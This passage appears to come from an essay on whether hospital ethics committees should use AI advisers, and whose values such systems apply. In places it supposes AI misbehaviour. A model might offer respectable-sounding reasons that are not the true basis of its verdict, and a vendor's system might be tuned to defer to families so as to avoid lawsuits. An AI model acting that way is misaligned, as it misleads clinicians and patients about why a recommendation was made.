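They were writing about programs trained on cases that ethicists had labeled acceptable or problematic. They anticipate the suggestion that a language model, which does offer explanations, could explain such a program's verdicts. They reply with the example of an obstetrician who recommends a cesarean so that he can get to the golf course, then searches online for respectable reasons. The reasons he finds may be good, but they aren't why he recommended it.

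Reasons that someone collects after choosing a conclusion show that a case for it exists, but not that this case is stronger than the case against. A hospital could answer that the family needs good reasons for the treatment, whatever caused the recommendation, and that the patient should have the cesarean if it really is safer. But the committee has to compare the two cases itself to judge whether it is safer. The reasons it then gives the family are its own.

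Byrnes and Robinson pose a dilemma about the AI's authority. If staff may ignore the AI, they'll follow it only when they already agree, so there is no point in asking it. If they must obey, nothing stops a bad recommendation. In the ventilator case, a secretary could end the patient's treatment by mistyping 20 percent as 2.

The dilemma leaves out the option of giving the verdict some weight. An evenly divided team could let a good adviser's opinion settle a case without promising to obey every opinion. Byrnes and Robinson acknowledge that people already treat human ethicists' advice this way, but reply that an ethicist argues back when staff disagree, and that staff can tell an ethicist things that don't fit a program's input form. Current language models can also argue back and take in such information to some extent. But staff who ignore a model's advice don't feel the pressure of having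 to face a colleague afterwards, so a hospital that wanted them to take an AI's arguments seriously would have to require a written reply.

Authority also determines who should answer for mistakes. Byrnes and Robinson point out that blame depends largely on who had the power to prevent the outcome. If hospital managers made the AI's verdict binding, they would have to answer for it, and blaming the seven members would be unfair.

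### How the arguments divide

In *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues (2023) collected the reasons for and against from 44 publications. They found reasons on both sides under each of the four principles below, although most of the reasons about justice counted against AI.

| Principle | Reasons for using AI | Reasons against |
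|---|---|---|
| Patient autonomy | It may predict better what an incapacitated patient would want | It may reduce a patient's wishes to statistics about similar people |
| Doing good | It could inform families and staff where no ethicist is available | It can fail in individual cases and misses context |
| Avoiding harm | It could relieve relatives of some of the stress of deciding | It could add stress by contradicting them, and weaken staff's ethical skills |
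| Justice | It could reduce bias in choosing patients for treatment | It could repeat old biases, or favor the hospital's budget |

The team searched for publications in September 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. Most of what they found concerned two proposed tools, and only one article drew on empirical research. The collection therefore reflects early opinion and is not a guide to current systems.

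Most of the reasons in the table are about how well AI would work. Someone who fears that an AI will misjudge individual patients is disputing premise 2, because good test results could change their mind. Few of the publications discussed whether anyone could explain or answer for an AI's recommendations. People who disagree about whether AI belongs in ethics consultation may therefore agree about standing and only expect different error rates.

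### Whose values the AI applies

The worry about hospital budgets is one version of a larger problem. Whoever builds an AI has to decide what counts as success. Susienka's example is a credit-scoring system that a bank sets up to avoid bad loans, even if that means rejecting reliable borrowers. A company that sold ethics advice to hospitals might similarly prefer a system that avoids lawsuits, and the system might then recommend continuing treatment whenever a relative objected to stopping. Members would see the cautious recommendations but not the company's reason for preferring them.

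Good intentions don't remove the problem. In February 2024, Google's Gemini image generator produced racially diverse German soldiers in 1943 uniforms because it had hidden instructions to show a range of people. Those errors were obvious, but it would be much harder to spot an AI system that deferred slightly too much to families or gave too little weight to patients' wishes.

Anthropic published a constitution in January 2026 that sets out how its Claude models should act. In it, the company accepts that current models may have flawed values, and gives this as a reason for putting human oversight first. A hospital that made such a model's moral verdicts binding would be trusting the model's values more than Anthropic does.

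Nobody vetted the values of human advisers either. A developer that publishes its principles has told the hospital more than most committee members ever will, although publishing them doesn't prove that the model follows them. AI models differ from human advisers mainly in their reach and in how much control the hospital has over them. A committee member affects only one hospital, which can replace the member if their views distort its advice. The hospital can't rewrite a company's model, and an update may change the model's priorities overnight.

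### One model, many committees

If many committees follow the same AI, they all repeat its mistakes. Suppose 100 hospitals each face the same ten kinds of hard case, each with a better answer. With invented figures like those used earlier, an AI that is right about eight of the ten kinds gives 800 good recommendations out of 1,000. Committees that are each right 71 percent of the time, independently of one another, give about 710.

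The AI makes fewer mistakes than the committees would, but its 200 mistakes are hard to find because all 100 hospitals agree on every kind of case, including the two they all get wrong. Without the AI, the committees would split about 71 to 29 on each kind of case. Anyone who compared their decisions would see that something was wrong, and the majority would almost always be right. Inconsistency between boards is unfair to the people it affects, but it also gives outsiders a reason to look for mistakes.

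Real committees share textbooks and guidelines, so most of them may make the same mistake even without AI, and they seldom compare decisions. A shared AI also has one advantage, which is that its developer can correct a mistake everywhere at once, but someone has to notice the mistake first. In medicine, patients' outcomes can expose a bad drug that every hospital uses. Ethics has few such signals, so losing disagreement among committees does more harm there.

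Byrnes and Robinson warn that once staff treat a system as authoritative, they are unlikely to notice when its recommendations are bad, and gaps in its training can become permanent. A board would make this worse if it later trained the system on decisions the board had copied from it. Hosseini and colleagues are also concerned that if a researcher drafts an application with one company's model and the board reviews it with another model from the same company, the review may be too favorable.

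Hospitals could preserve some disagreement by using models from different developers, although those models may share mistakes. The votes members cast before seeing the AI's verdict are a better source of disagreement. If hospitals pooled those votes without patients' names, a reviewer might find that members at 40 hospitals had independently voted against the AI in the same kind of case. That wouldn't prove the AI wrong, but the reviewer would know which of the ten kinds of case to examine first.
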